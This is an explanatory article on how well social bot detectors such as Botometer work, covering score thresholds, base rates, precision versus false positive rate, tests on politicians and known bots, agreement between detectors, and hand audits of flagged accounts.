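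Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the right base rate depends on the sample, and that a collection of suspicious accounts would need a high one. Botometer used 15% for everybody. A user with a better estimate $b$ can convert the CAP:

$$\frac{\text{new CAP}}{1 - \text{new CAP}} = \frac{\text{CAP}}{1 - \text{CAP}} \times \frac{b/(1-b)}{0.15/0.85}.$$

An account with a CAP of 90% has a 98% chance of being a bot if half the population are bots, but only a 34% chance if one in a hundred are.

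This conversion corrects only for the base rate. The score curves come from Botometer's labelled accounts, and if those include few humans who have tweeted only once, the human curve will be too low at the scores such people get. Their CAP will then be too high, whatever the base rate. Botometer also counts partly automated accounts as bots, so a high "Complete Automation Probability" doesn't mean that the account is completely automated.

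### This score, or this score and above?

Botometer's makers have defined CAP in two ways. The 2019 paper defines it as the probability that an account is a bot given its score, and *Social Bots* repeats this. The 2022 tutorial and its journal version, both by Yang and colleagues, define it as the probability that an account "with a given score or greater" is a bot.

The share of bots among accounts with a given score can differ greatly from the share among accounts with that score or higher. Suppose the toy detector scores 2,000 accounts, of which 300 are bots. Among accounts that score almost exactly 0.7, 29% are bots. Among all accounts that score 0.7 or more, there are 153 bots and 153 humans, so 50% are bots. The second figure is higher because it includes accounts with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. The 50% is the precision of a threshold at 0.7, while the 29% is the probability that an individual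 account scoring 0.7 is a bot.

The 2019 definition is almost certainly right for version 3. The paper gives the full calculation, and the makers would hardly have needed such carefully fitted curves just to count the accounts above a score. Which definition applies to version 4 is less clear. The tutorial mentions that Botometer's website also described CAP in terms of accounts above a score, so the calculation may have changed, or only the explanation.

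Since both interpretations are possible, a cautious reader judging one account can assume that CAP covers all higher scores too, so the account's own probability of being automated may be lower than its CAP. To estimate the precision of a threshold, the reader can instead assume that CAP applies only to the exact score, in which case the precision should be at least as high as the CAP at that threshold.

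### One minus precision is not the false positive rate

Suppose that a detector, at some threshold, catches 80% of bots and flags 5% of humans. Among 10,000 accounts, the results depend on the base rate:

| Base rate | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 15% | 1,200 | 425 | 74% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The false positive rate is 5% in every row, but the share of flagged accounts that are human (one minus precision) rises from 6% to 86%.

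In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues confuse these two measures. Their example is an account with a score of 0.96 and a CAP of 90%. They explain, correctly under their definition of CAP, that 10% of the accounts above that score are human. They then conclude that a threshold of 0.96 has "a false positive rate of 10%", but that 10% is one minus precision.

The real false positive rate would be much lower. With the assumed 15% of bots, a sample of 10,000 accounts would contain 1,500 bots and 8,500 humans. If the threshold catches 900 of the bots and 10% of the flagged accounts are human, the detector has flagged 100 humans, a false positive rate of 1.2%. At a false positive rate of 10%, it would flag 850 humans, and precision would drop to 51%.

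A researcher who picks a threshold of 0.96 because they are willing to flag 10% of humans as bots has set it far stricter than necessary and will miss many bots.

### The thresholds that studies have used

Researchers who want to count bots have to classify each account as a bot or not, and most have used a score threshold of 0.5, often out of habit. *Botometer 101* notes that 0.5 is the most common choice, and *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of tweets about COVID-19, adopts it for that reason. *Social Bots' Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter* also bases its 0.5 threshold on previous studies. Using the same threshold as earlier studies makes results a little easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that 0.5 suits the accounts being studied.

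In *Red Bots Do It Better*, Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) studied nearly a million accounts that tweeted about the 2018 US midterm elections. Because version 3 of the detector had rescaled the scores, they lowered the threshold to 0.3, which they judged to be as sensitive as 0.5 had been in earlier versions. They also argued for the lower threshold on the grounds that bots had become more sophisticated. The detector flagged 21.1% of the accounts. Adjusting the threshold was clearly better than ignoring the change of scale, but it kept any faults of the old threshold.

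Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) used a threshold of 0.43 on version 2, chosen after testing. A threshold near 0.43 gave the highest accuracy on 206 accounts labelled by a third party, and the best threshold on another 100 hand-labelled accounts was also below 0.5. Pew explained that which error is worse depends on the purpose, and that it wanted the most accurate overall picture of how many bots share links. Testing a threshold is much better than choosing one out of habit, but 206 accounts are too few to distinguish 0.43 from 0.45 reliably, because each account shifts the accuracy by about half a percentage point.

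Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2022), in *Brexit and bots*, later used the same number on a different scale, counting unverified accounts as bots if their CAP was at least 0.43. On the toy detector, a CAP of 0.43 corresponds to a bot score of about 0.81, so this rule is likely to be much stricter than Pew's. They chose the threshold so that the top 7% of users would count as bots. That fixes the overall number of bots in advance, so it can't be a finding, though changes over time can be. They found that the daily share of bots rose from around 2% to 11% on the day of the 2019 UK election. When they repeated the analysis with other thresholds, the number of bots changed but the behaviour they observed did not.

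Some studies used other thresholds. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser list 0.76, from Keller and Klinger's study of German party followers, and a CAP of 0.25, from Zhang and colleagues. On the toy detector, that CAP corresponds to a bot score of 0.65, which is stricter than the usual 0.5, although Rauchfleisch and Kaiser call it "rather low". *Botometer 101* also mentions thresholds of 0.7 in Grinberg and colleagues' study of fake news and 0.8 in Broniatowski and colleagues' study of the vaccine debate. Neither source explains why these studies chose their thresholds.

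| Threshold | Applied to | Used by | Reason or likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | CAP | Zhang and colleagues | Stricter than it looks |
| 0.3 | Bot score, version 3 | Luceri and colleagues | Meant to match 0.5 in earlier versions |
| 0.43 | Bot score, version 2 | Pew Research Center | Highest accuracy on labelled accounts |
| 0.43 | CAP, version 4 | Bruno and colleagues | Flags the top 7% of users |
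| 0.5 | Bot score | Most studies | Often habit |
| 0.7 | Bot score | Grinberg and colleagues | Fewer false alarms, more missed bots |
| 0.76 | Bot score | Keller and Klinger | Fewer false alarms, more missed bots |
| 0.8 | Bot score | Broniatowski and colleagues | Fewer false alarms, more missed bots |

The choice of threshold can considerably change the share of accounts classified as bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil scored the followers of German parties in May 2019, 51.8% counted as bots at a threshold of 0.76 and 67% at 0.5. They argue that researchers can get almost any number of bots by changing the threshold, and that the method is circular.

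Studies that use other detectors also have to choose a threshold. *Gender dynamics on Twitter during the 2020 U.S. Democratic presidential primary* used BotHunter, a random forest trained on accounts from 2017, with several thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8. BotHunter's developers had found that this range best balanced precision and recall on their own labelled data. Using several thresholds is sensible, but the best range for those data may not have been the best for a political primary three years later.

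The archived scores in Botometer X come from BotometerLite, so a threshold of 0.5 or 0.76 taken from an older study was chosen for a different model. Thresholds on CAP can't be used either, because the results shown in OSoMe's documentation don't include a CAP.

### The cashtag study

Yang and colleagues show in their tutorial how a threshold can decide the answer to a research question. They asked which of three topics bots amplified most: the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, the cryptocurrency Floki, or Apple shares. They collected 2,000 tweets for each of the cashtags $SHIB, $FLOKI and $AAPL, which work like hashtags but start with a dollar sign. After they removed accounts that didn't tweet in English, between 1,819 and 1,893 tweets remained for each cashtag. They scored the accounts with version 4 and counted tweets rather than accounts, so an account that tweeted ten times counted ten times.

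They compared the topics in three ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of tweets from accounts above 0.5 | $SHIB highest, then $FLOKI, then $AAPL |
| Share of tweets from accounts above 0.7 | $AAPL highest; no significant difference between $SHIB and $FLOKI |
| Comparison of all the scores | $SHIB and $FLOKI higher than $AAPL; no significant difference between the two |

Apple had the smallest share of tweets from likely bots with a threshold of 0.5 and the largest with a threshold of 0.7. The difference between Apple and the cryptocurrencies was significant at both thresholds (p < 0.001), so a researcher who had tried only one would have seen no reason to doubt the result.

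This happens because many of the cryptocurrency tweets came from accounts with scores around 0.6, while more of the Apple tweets came from accounts with scores close to 1. Suppose that out of 100 cryptocurrency tweets, 40 come from accounts scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 and 10 from accounts scoring above 0.7, while out of 100 Apple tweets, 10 come from the lower range and 25 from the higher. With a threshold of 0.5, 50 cryptocurrency tweets and 35 Apple tweets would count as coming from bots. With a threshold of 0.7, the counts would be 10 and 25.

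Yang and colleagues conclude that the cryptocurrency discussions show more automated activity overall, but that the Apple discussion has more highly automated accounts. Another possible reading is that many of the accounts scoring around 0.6 belonged to people who promote cryptocurrencies enthusiastically and look slightly like bots. The scores are consistent with both readings, and the case study includes no hand-labelled accounts that could show which is right.

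The significance tests are probably too optimistic as well, because they treat every tweet as independent evidence, although the 1,893 $FLOKI tweets came from only 860 accounts. One account that repeatedly replied to tweets about NFTs with the same advertisement produced a visible spike near 0.89 in the scores for both cryptocurrencies. The paper presents the study as a demonstration and warns against generalising from it.

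### How to choose a threshold

Some questions don't need a threshold. *Social Bots* recommends comparing the distribution of scores in the group of interest with that in a baseline group, partly because many accounts mix automatic and manual posting and don't fit a yes-or-no answer. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off and allows statistical tests. It doesn't remove the detector's biases, though, so a group with more new users may have higher scores for that reason alone.

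When a researcher does need a verdict on each account, the following procedure builds on the tutorial's advice:

1. Draw a random sample of accounts from the population under study, and have at least two people label each one without seeing its score. Write down beforehand what counts as a bot, and report how often the labellers agree. If bots are rare, label extra accounts with high scores and correct for this with weights, because a random sample of 200 accounts with 15% bots contains only 30 of them. With 30 bots, an estimated recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.
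2. Check whether the detector works on these accounts at all. If the labelled bots don't generally score higher than the labelled humans, no threshold will help.
3. Decide how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a missed bot costs $C_{FN}$, flagging an account is worthwhile when its probability of being a bot is greater than $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$. If the two errors are equally bad, that is 50%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed bot, it is 90%.
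4. Choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on one part of the labelled sample. Measure precision and recall on the other part, since a threshold nearly always looks best on the accounts used to choose it.
5. Repeat the main analysis at several other thresholds and report all the results, including any that change the conclusion.

*Opinion manipulation on Farsi Twitter* follows much of the first step. The researchers' own group labelled 495 of 1,163 randomly sampled accounts, and trained workshop participants labelled the other 668. Up to three participants judged each account, and their agreement was about 0.67 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then divided the CAP scale into intervals so that the labels within each interval varied as little as possible. They wanted to separate genuine users from likely opinion manipulators, so their cut-offs might not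 suit a study of automation, even on Farsi Twitter.

The table shows how much the costs matter for the toy detector, using the same 2,000 accounts as before, 300 of them bots. Its last three columns give the total cost of errors under different assumptions.

| Threshold | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision | Recall | Both errors cost 1 | A missed bot costs 5 | A false alarm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
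| 0.5 | 225 | 425 | 35% | 75% | 500 | 800 | 4,325 |
| 0.7 | 153 | 153 | 50% | 51% | 300 | 888 | 1,677 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 17 | 77% | 19% | 260 | 1,232 | 413 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 300 | 1,500 | 300 |

If the two errors are equally bad, 0.9 is the best of these options. If a missed bot is five times as bad as a false alarm, 0.5 is best, even though about two-thirds of the accounts it flags are human. An advertiser who wants to know how many of a celebrity's followers are fake might weigh the errors this way. In the 2018 survey, Yang and colleagues found that frequent users of Botometer worried more about missed bots, while occasional users, who might be checking their own account, worried more about false alarms.

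If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed bot, flagging nobody is better than using any of the three thresholds. A platform that suspends accounts, or a journalist who names them, may well be in this position. Either could still use the score to decide which accounts to examine first.

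## Testing detectors on accounts whose nature is known

To count a detector's mistakes, researchers need accounts they can confidently label as human or bot. Members of parliament are real people, and accounts whose operators call them bots almost certainly are bots. Critics have scored both kinds with Botometer and found many errors, although testing on such accounts is less straightforward than it seems.

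### Politicians and labelled bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser ran the most thorough of these tests. Every night from 3 March to 2 June 2019, they recorded version 3's score for each account in five datasets. This gave them 374,724 valid scores for 4,134 accounts.

| Dataset | Accounts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| German politicians | 516 humans | A list of confirmed official accounts of members of parliament |
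| US politicians | 502 humans | Members of Congress on Twitter |
| New bots | 928 bots | Botwiki, plus other accounts labelled as bots |
| German bots | 27 bots | Bots that tweet in German |
| Makers' dataset | 699 bots, 1,462 humans | Annotators working with Botometer's makers |

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expected Botometer to do well because a human coder could easily tell the politicians from the labelled bots, and because Botometer had trained on the makers' dataset. They calculated the AUC from each account's average score over the three months, which smooths out daily noise and probably helped Botometer a little. The last column of the next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve after they resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots.

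| Accounts compared | AUC | Precision-recall area with 15% bots |
|---|---|---|
| US politicians and new bots | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Makers' dataset | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| All five datasets | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| German politicians and new bots | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| German politicians and German bots | 0.76 | 0.27 |

Botometer separated the new bots from US politicians much better than from German politicians. Both comparisons used the same bots, so the German politicians must have scored higher than the Americans.

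With bots making up 15% of accounts, a threshold of 0.76 gave 59% precision and about 20% recall on the combined data. For German politicians and the new bots, precision was 24% and recall was 10%. A CAP threshold of 0.25 instead gave 55% precision and 29% recall on the combined data.

The low precision on the combined data comes mostly from the bots that Botometer missed. Among 100,000 accounts, 15,000 of them bots, a recall of 20% means that Botometer finds 3,000 bots. A precision of 59% then implies that it also wrongly flags about 2,100 humans, a false positive rate of only 2.5%. If it found 80% of the bots at the same false positive rate, its precision would be 85%.

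The same bots gave an AUC of 0.93 against US politicians, even though only a tenth of the bots scored above 0.76. Both results are possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If nearly all the members of Congress scored close to 0, a bot with a score of 0.4 would rank above them and still fall far below 0.76. A test by Gallwitz and Kreil fits this explanation. In May 2019, Botometer missed 60.7% of Botwiki's bots and 36% of another set of known bots, from *New Scientist*.

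### Had Botometer already seen Congress?

In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5. When they repeated the test in May 2019, the figure was 0.4%. Other groups they tested that month did much worse:

| Group, May 2019 | Share that Botometer classified as bots |
|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | 10.5% |
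| Nobel laureates | 12% |
| Female directors | 14% |
| Reuters journalists | 17.7% |
| Staff of UN Women | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | 35.9% |

Gallwitz and Kreil suggest in a footnote that Botometer's makers may have added the Congress accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the second test only showed that Botometer could correctly classify accounts it had been trained on. Their evidence is the sudden improvement, which could have other causes.

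Version 3 replaced version 2 in May 2018, between the two tests, and changed the scale of the scores. Luceri and colleagues judged that 0.3 on the new scale was about as sensitive as 0.5 on the old one, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged fewer people anyway. But this can hardly be the whole explanation, because more than a third of dpa's staff still scored above 0.5. The makers' paper on version 3 also introduced the dataset of celebrities labelled as human. Members of Congress have a lot in common with celebrities on Twitter, such as verified accounts and many followers, so a classifier could have learned to recognise members as human without being trained on their accounts.

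If Botometer was trained on members of Congress or on celebrities, that would explain why it did so much better on US politicians than on journalists. It would also affect how to read Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results, since they collected their scores in the same spring. Their AUC of 0.93 for US politicians may overstate Botometer's performance, and the 0.77 for German politicians may be closer to how well it could do on people unlike those in its training data.

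Some of Gallwitz and Kreil's other examples are less certain. They count @Reuters as a false positive, but a news agency could well use software to post its headlines. Their case is stronger for @POTUS, the US president's account, which scored 3.2 out of 5 in January 2021 and 3.8 in May 2022. Having staff write the president's tweets would not make the account a bot.

### The makers' reply

In response to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated and argued that version 4 performs better.

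Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found automation in only one of the 27 politicians' accounts that scored above 0.76 on Botometer. Most of the others were largely inactive and had not tweeted during the study, which suggests that Botometer's trouble with quiet accounts caused most of these false positives.

For the second answer, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues tested version 4's design on the critics' accounts. With Botwiki left out of the training data, it reached an F1 of 0.84 on US politicians and bots, and 0.80 on German politicians and the same bots. The German result is hard to interpret because two-thirds of the accounts were bots (875 bots and 433 politicians). A program that called every account a bot would have a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%, which also gives an F1 of 0.80. Version 4 may have reached that figure with fewer false positives and more missed bots, but the F1 alone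 doesn't show whether it did.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that version 4 is better overall, but they maintain that it still has too little training data in other languages, that its scores may still change over time, and that it remains unclear what type of bot it identifies.

In their 2022 tutorial, Yang and colleagues accuse unnamed critics of disingenuously choosing small sets of accounts with many false positives to argue that no detector works or that social bots don't exist. This description would be unfair to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who write that Botometer can still be useful and mainly ask researchers to validate its results. Yang and colleagues also ask critics to publish the accounts they label so that developers can improve their detectors.

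Once developers train a detector on these accounts, the accounts no longer provide an independent test. The public version 4 was trained on Botwiki's bots and on a dataset called "kaiser", whose 875 bots and 499 politicians include most of the 928 new bots and 502 US politicians from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study. Correct classifications of these accounts therefore show little about how version 4 treats other politicians or other self-declared bots. The German politicians don't appear in the published list of training data, so they might have remained a fair test of false positives, but version 4 stopped scoring live accounts in 2023.

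### Accounts that don't tweet in English

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser compared Botometer's English score with its language-independent score, which ignores wording. The English score had the higher AUC on a dataset from Botometer's makers (0.90 compared with 0.86), but the lower AUC for German politicians and German bots (0.68 compared with 0.76). This supports the makers' advice to use the language-independent score for accounts that don't tweet in English.

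In one apparent exception, the English score did better (0.82 compared with 0.77) at separating German politicians from the new bots, most of which tweeted in English. It may have been better at recognising English-language bots. It may also have picked up the difference between German and English, which would have separated the two groups without detecting automation. A researcher could rule out this effect of language by testing humans and bots that tweet in the same language.

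Botometer's language-independent score also worked much less well for German politicians than for American ones, so ignoring the words doesn't eliminate the difference. The two groups may have differed in activity, follower counts and resemblance to accounts in the training data, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference was due to language.

Botometer also had trouble with Arabic accounts. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019) compared its scores with human ratings and found a moderate correlation. On its scale of 0 to 5, Botometer tended to score obvious humans above 0 and highly suspicious accounts below 5. It gave people high scores if they had joined recently and tweeted little, or if fake accounts followed them. Scoring people higher because of fake followers is particularly unfair, since they can't fully control who follows them.

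### Scores that change over time

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected scores every day, so they could check how often an account crossed a threshold. The table shows the share of accounts that scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on at least one other day during the three months.

| Accounts | Bot score threshold of 0.76 | CAP threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| New bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
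| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Bots in the makers' dataset | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Humans in the makers' dataset | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1% |

An account counted as having crossed the threshold if it did so on even one day in three months, so the figures don't mean that a quarter of the new bots changed classification from one day to the next. Bots may have crossed more often than humans because more of them had scores near the threshold. The total share of detected bots could have stayed about the same if roughly as many accounts rose above the threshold as fell below it. Lists of individual bots are less reliable, and a researcher who scores the same accounts a month later should expect a somewhat different list.

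Checking accounts repeatedly and flagging any whose score ever exceeds 0.76 would catch at least 27% of the new bots, compared with about 10% in the main analysis. But it would also flag at least 7.4% of the German politicians. Averaging scores over several days is safer for researchers who want to avoid false accusations.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also doubt that comparing distributions of scores, which Botometer's makers recommend, avoids the problems of a threshold. When they resampled all their comparisons to contain 15% bots, the distributions still looked different. The distributions for the groups of humans also differed from one another. One political debate may therefore have higher scores than another because different kinds of people take part in it, even if both have the same share of bots.

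### The same bots, different detectors

So far, the tests have covered one detector. Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO*, collected more than 1.5 million bots in over 20 classes, most of which came from separate botnets or earlier studies. They scored up to 1,000 accounts from each of 20 classes with Botometer and counted those above 0.5. These are some of the results:

| Class of bot | Share that Botometer detected |
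|---|---|
| Retweeters of an Italian political candidate | 99.4% |
| Fake followers | 96.8% |
| Two groups that attacked journalists in August 2017 | 59.1% and 83.1% |
| Accounts caught with honeypots | 27.7% |
| Hand-labelled bots with about 1,000 followers | 20.9% |
| Hand-labelled bots with about 1 million followers | 1.3% |
| Accounts that DeBot, another detector, had flagged | 7.7% |
| "Bursty Bots" | 2.8% |

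The Bursty Bots belonged to a botnet of about 500,000 accounts that lured people to blacklisted websites. Each account posted a few tweets with links immediately after it was created and then stopped posting. Botometer gave them an average score of 0.04, wrongly rating them as humanlike. Later versions mistook people who had tweeted only once for bots, perhaps because the developers had since added the pornographic spam bots to the training data.

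Botometer was less likely to detect hand-labelled bots with more followers. It may have treated popularity as a sign that an account was human. The annotators may also have mislabelled some of these accounts, since large organisations and celebrities often run their accounts with both software and human staff.

In this test, Botometer detected more than 90% of the bots in ten of the 20 classes, and one of those ten contained a single account. Its average detection rate across all 20 classes was 63%. The fake followers are probably counted twice, because one class has exactly as many accounts as three others put together. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) overstates these results when it says that Botometer reached over 90% accuracy on most bot datasets.

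Echeverría and colleagues then trained a detector. When every class was represented in the training data, it classified up to 98% of the test accounts correctly. When they limited each class to 500 bots so that the big botnets couldn't dominate, its best accuracy was 94%. They then ran the test that gives the paper its name, "Leave One Botnet Out". They removed one class of bots from the training data, retrained the detector and tested it on that class, repeating this 100 times for each of 13 classes. On average, the detector found only 57.5% of the bots in the missing class, and for three classes it found less than 3%.

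The results for two classes were almost the reverse of Botometer's:

| Class | Botometer | LOBO detector, trained without this class |
|---|---|---|
| Retweeters of an Italian candidate | 99.4% | 0.7% |
| Bursty Bots | 2.8% | 98.1% |

Training data may explain Botometer's success with the Italian retweeters. According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, Cresci and colleagues had found that an earlier version of Botometer was poor at detecting newer spambots. Botometer's makers later added Cresci and colleagues' collection, which includes these retweeters, to its training data. If they did so before Echeverría and colleagues ran their test, Botometer was tested on bots it had been trained on.

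A few training examples sometimes improved detection greatly. After Echeverría and colleagues added 32 of the Italian retweeters to the training data, their detector found 95% of the others. A platform that catches a few dozen bots from a new botnet may therefore be able to find most of the rest quickly. This works best when the bots are very similar. For the accounts caught with honeypots, even 256 examples raised the share found only from 80% to 84%.

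### When agreement means little

For most Twitter accounts, nobody knows whether the account is a bot, but researchers can still check whether detectors agree. The share of accounts on which they agree is a misleading measure when bots are rare. If two detectors each flag 4% of accounts at random, they will agree on about 92% of accounts, because both leave most accounts unflagged.

Cohen's kappa, which researchers also use to measure agreement between annotators, corrects for chance agreement. The two random detectors would have a kappa of about 0 despite their 92% agreement. The Jaccard index is the number of accounts that both detectors flag divided by the number that at least one flags. It ignores the accounts that neither flags, but it doesn't correct for chance.

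In *Insights into elections*, Schuchard and Crooks (2021) ran three detectors on 3.2 million accounts that had tweeted about the 2018 US midterm elections. DeBot detects accounts that act in sync. Botometer and Bot-hunter are random forests, and Schuchard and Crooks used a strict threshold of 0.8 for both. Botometer flagged 121,780 accounts, Bot-hunter 130,553 and DeBot 20,605. The chance figures and kappas below are calculated from these counts.

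| Detectors | Accounts that both flagged | Expected by chance | Jaccard index | Agreement on all accounts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botometer and Bot-hunter | 16,565 | 4,965 | 7.6% | 93% | 0.10 |
| DeBot and Bot-hunter | 1,477 | 840 | 1.1% | 95% | 0.01 |
| DeBot and Botometer | 388 | 784 | 0.3% | 96% | −0.01 |

(The published Jaccard indices are slightly too high for these counts, which imply 7.0% for Botometer and Bot-hunter.)

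Botometer and Bot-hunter agreed slightly more often than expected by chance. DeBot and Botometer flagged the same accounts half as often as expected by chance. Only eight accounts were flagged by all three detectors, compared with about 32 expected by chance.

Schuchard and Crooks conclude that different detectors find different types of bots, so researchers should use several. This is plausible, since an account can tweet in sync with others without looking unusual by itself. But some of the disagreement comes from missing data. DeBot's results came from an archive of accounts it had already detected, and it had examined only a limited part of Twitter. Botometer couldn't score accounts that Twitter had suspended. The comparison counts an account as "not flagged" even if the detector never examined it.

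Schuchard and Crooks classified an account as a bot if any of their detectors flagged it. This method also combines the detectors' false positives. It classified 254,492 accounts as bots, about twice as many as Botometer or Bot-hunter alone. Without hand-checked accounts, it isn't possible to tell how many of the extra ones were bots.

In *Bot, or not?* (2021), Martini and colleagues compared three detection methods popular with social scientists. They concluded that the methods flagged very different accounts and that researchers should take particular care in choosing one, according to *Evaluation of social bot detection models* (Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk, 2022).

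Botometer's labels agreed better with people's. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, they matched the annotators' labels for 79% of accounts, with a kappa of 0.5, compared with 0.41 among the annotators. That sample left out the undecided cases, so the result doesn't apply to Twitter as a whole. Even high agreement wouldn't prove that either Botometer's or the annotators' labels were right. A classifier trained on human judgments can learn the annotators' mistakes, and two detectors trained on the same datasets can both misclassify the same person.

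### Do obvious cases show anything about hidden ones?

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser argue that a detector should at least be able to tell obvious bots from obvious humans. That is a fair standard for a person, who can read "I'm a bot" in a profile or recognise a politician's name, but other cases may be easier for a classifier that relies on posting patterns and follower counts. Botometer missed most of Botwiki's self-declared bots but caught nearly all the undeclared Italian retweeters, though the two tests used different versions. Missing declared bots therefore doesn't prove that a detector will miss hidden ones.

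The opposite inference is also unsafe. Torusdağ and colleagues compared published results for version 3 of Botometer with their own tests of two other detectors, each trained on one collection of accounts and tested on another. Botometer had the highest AUC in 30 of 42 comparisons. But its results depended heavily on the test accounts:

| Test accounts | Botometer's AUC with different training data |
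|---|---|
| Botwiki bots and verified humans | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Humans, and bots that promoted stocks | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| Humans, and Italian bots with suspicious retweet timing | 0.45 to 0.71 |

Botometer separated Botwiki's bots from verified humans almost perfectly, whatever its training data. Across the same training sets, its results on the stock and retweet bots ranged from slightly worse than guessing to mediocre. Researchers had identified those bots by coordination or timing, so their labels are less certain than Botwiki's, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Even so, a detector's near-perfect result on self-declared bots is evidently a poor guide to how well it will detect bots that try to pass as people.

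The comparison by Torusdağ and colleagues is also limited because they couldn't run Botometer on their datasets. It needed live accounts, and many were gone. They attribute some of Botometer's results to version 4, but those results came from an experiment that used single random forests similar to version 3. Their conclusion that Botometer is the best detector they studied is reasonable for its general approach, but they didn't test the version researchers were using at the time.

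The other two detectors were also less accurate on new data. They correctly classified between 92% and 99% of accounts like those used in the original studies, but on a mixture of Botwiki accounts and accounts that Botometer users had reported, one was right 57% of the time and the other 24%.

Newer methods can still be unpredictable on unfamiliar data. Qiao and colleagues tested detectors on two datasets that none of the detectors had trained on. One standard neural network averaged 54% accuracy on the newer dataset, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points across five training runs that differed only in their random starting values. The researchers also tested general-purpose language models without any special training, and GPT-5.4-nano classified 48% of accounts correctly on TwiBot-20 and 40% on the newer dataset. Their own method reached 80% and 96%, but two datasets are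 too few to show that it would work everywhere.

Test results also depend on which human accounts are chosen. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues found that a rival detector, tweetbotornot2, tends to give verified accounts low bot scores, even automated ones such as @twittersupport. Of the US politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data, 98% were verified. A detector could therefore do very well on them just by checking whether an account is verified, and then fail on ordinary people, most of whom were not.

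Tests on known humans are still good evidence that false positives happen. If a detector flags a Nobel laureate who writes her own tweets, it has made a mistake, however its makers define a bot. But these tests can't provide a false positive rate for Twitter users in general. In May 2019, Botometer's rate was 0.4% for members of Congress and 35.9% for dpa's staff, and the rate for a random sample of Twitter users might have been between those figures or outside them.

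Gallwitz and Kreil recognise this problem with hand-picked lists, including their own. Real users behave in far more ways than any list can cover, and malicious bots are unlikely to behave like bots in a public catalogue. They argue that the only realistic test is to inspect the accounts that a detector flags in an actual study, which they then did. This shows how many of the flagged accounts are human, but not how many bots the detector missed, because those bots are among the unflagged accounts.

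To measure how many hidden bots a detector misses, researchers can build some themselves, so that they know exactly how much of each account is automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, and also Torusdağ and colleagues, describe an experiment in which Grimme and colleagues created three kinds of Twitter bots. One kind only retweeted, another was partly under human control, and the third retweeted and also posted tweets that people had written in advance. Botometer could not classify the hybrid and fully automated accounts accurately. In another experiment that Torusdağ and colleagues cite, Freitas and colleagues ran 120 Twitter bots with different profiles, and Twitter detected only 31% of them. That figure can't be applied to hidden bots in general, because a commercial or government operator might hide bots better or worse than a university team. The method also exposes real users to deceptive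 accounts, so there are ethical limits on how realistic researchers can make them.

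## Checking flagged accounts by hand and correcting the count

Few researchers have checked by hand the accounts that a detector flagged in a real study. In one check, about four in five flagged accounts looked automated, and in another, none did.

### How to audit a list of flagged accounts

An audit estimates precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots. The auditor draws a sample from the list of flagged accounts, examines each one and decides whether software runs it. The sample has to represent the whole list, so it can't consist only of the strangest or highest-scoring accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted one list by bot score and took every 2,500th account. This method covered all the score levels evenly, and anyone with the same list can use it to draw the same sample. A random draw works just as well.

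The auditor can look at several kinds of evidence:

- the posting client, meaning the app that sent each tweet (a phone app suggests a person, while a service such as IFTTT, which can post whenever a website publishes something new, suggests automation)
- timing, such as tweets at the same minute of every hour or no pause for sleep
- replies, and whether they fit what the other person wrote
- identity, and whether the name and photo match someone who also appears on, say, a hospital's staff page

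No single item is enough to tell whether an account is a bot. For instance, someone who read only @LastQuake's earthquake alerts would think it was a bot, while someone who read only its replies would think it was a person.

As with any hand-labelled sample, at least two people should judge each account independently, using written criteria and without seeing its score. Cresci and colleagues say the criteria should be published, and they prefer rating an account's degree of automation to a yes-or-no label. Including some accounts that the detector did not flag helps keep the auditors from guessing the expected answer.

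Auditors also need a way to record doubtful cases and accounts that no longer exist. Dropping these makes the result look more certain than it is, so it is safer to calculate precision twice, once counting all the doubtful accounts as bots and once counting them as humans.

### What the audits found

Keller and Klinger reported that the share of social bots among the followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, Keller and Klinger could not name one credible example when asked. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore repeated the analysis in May 2019, using Botometer with the same threshold of 0.76. It flagged 270,572 of the 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots.

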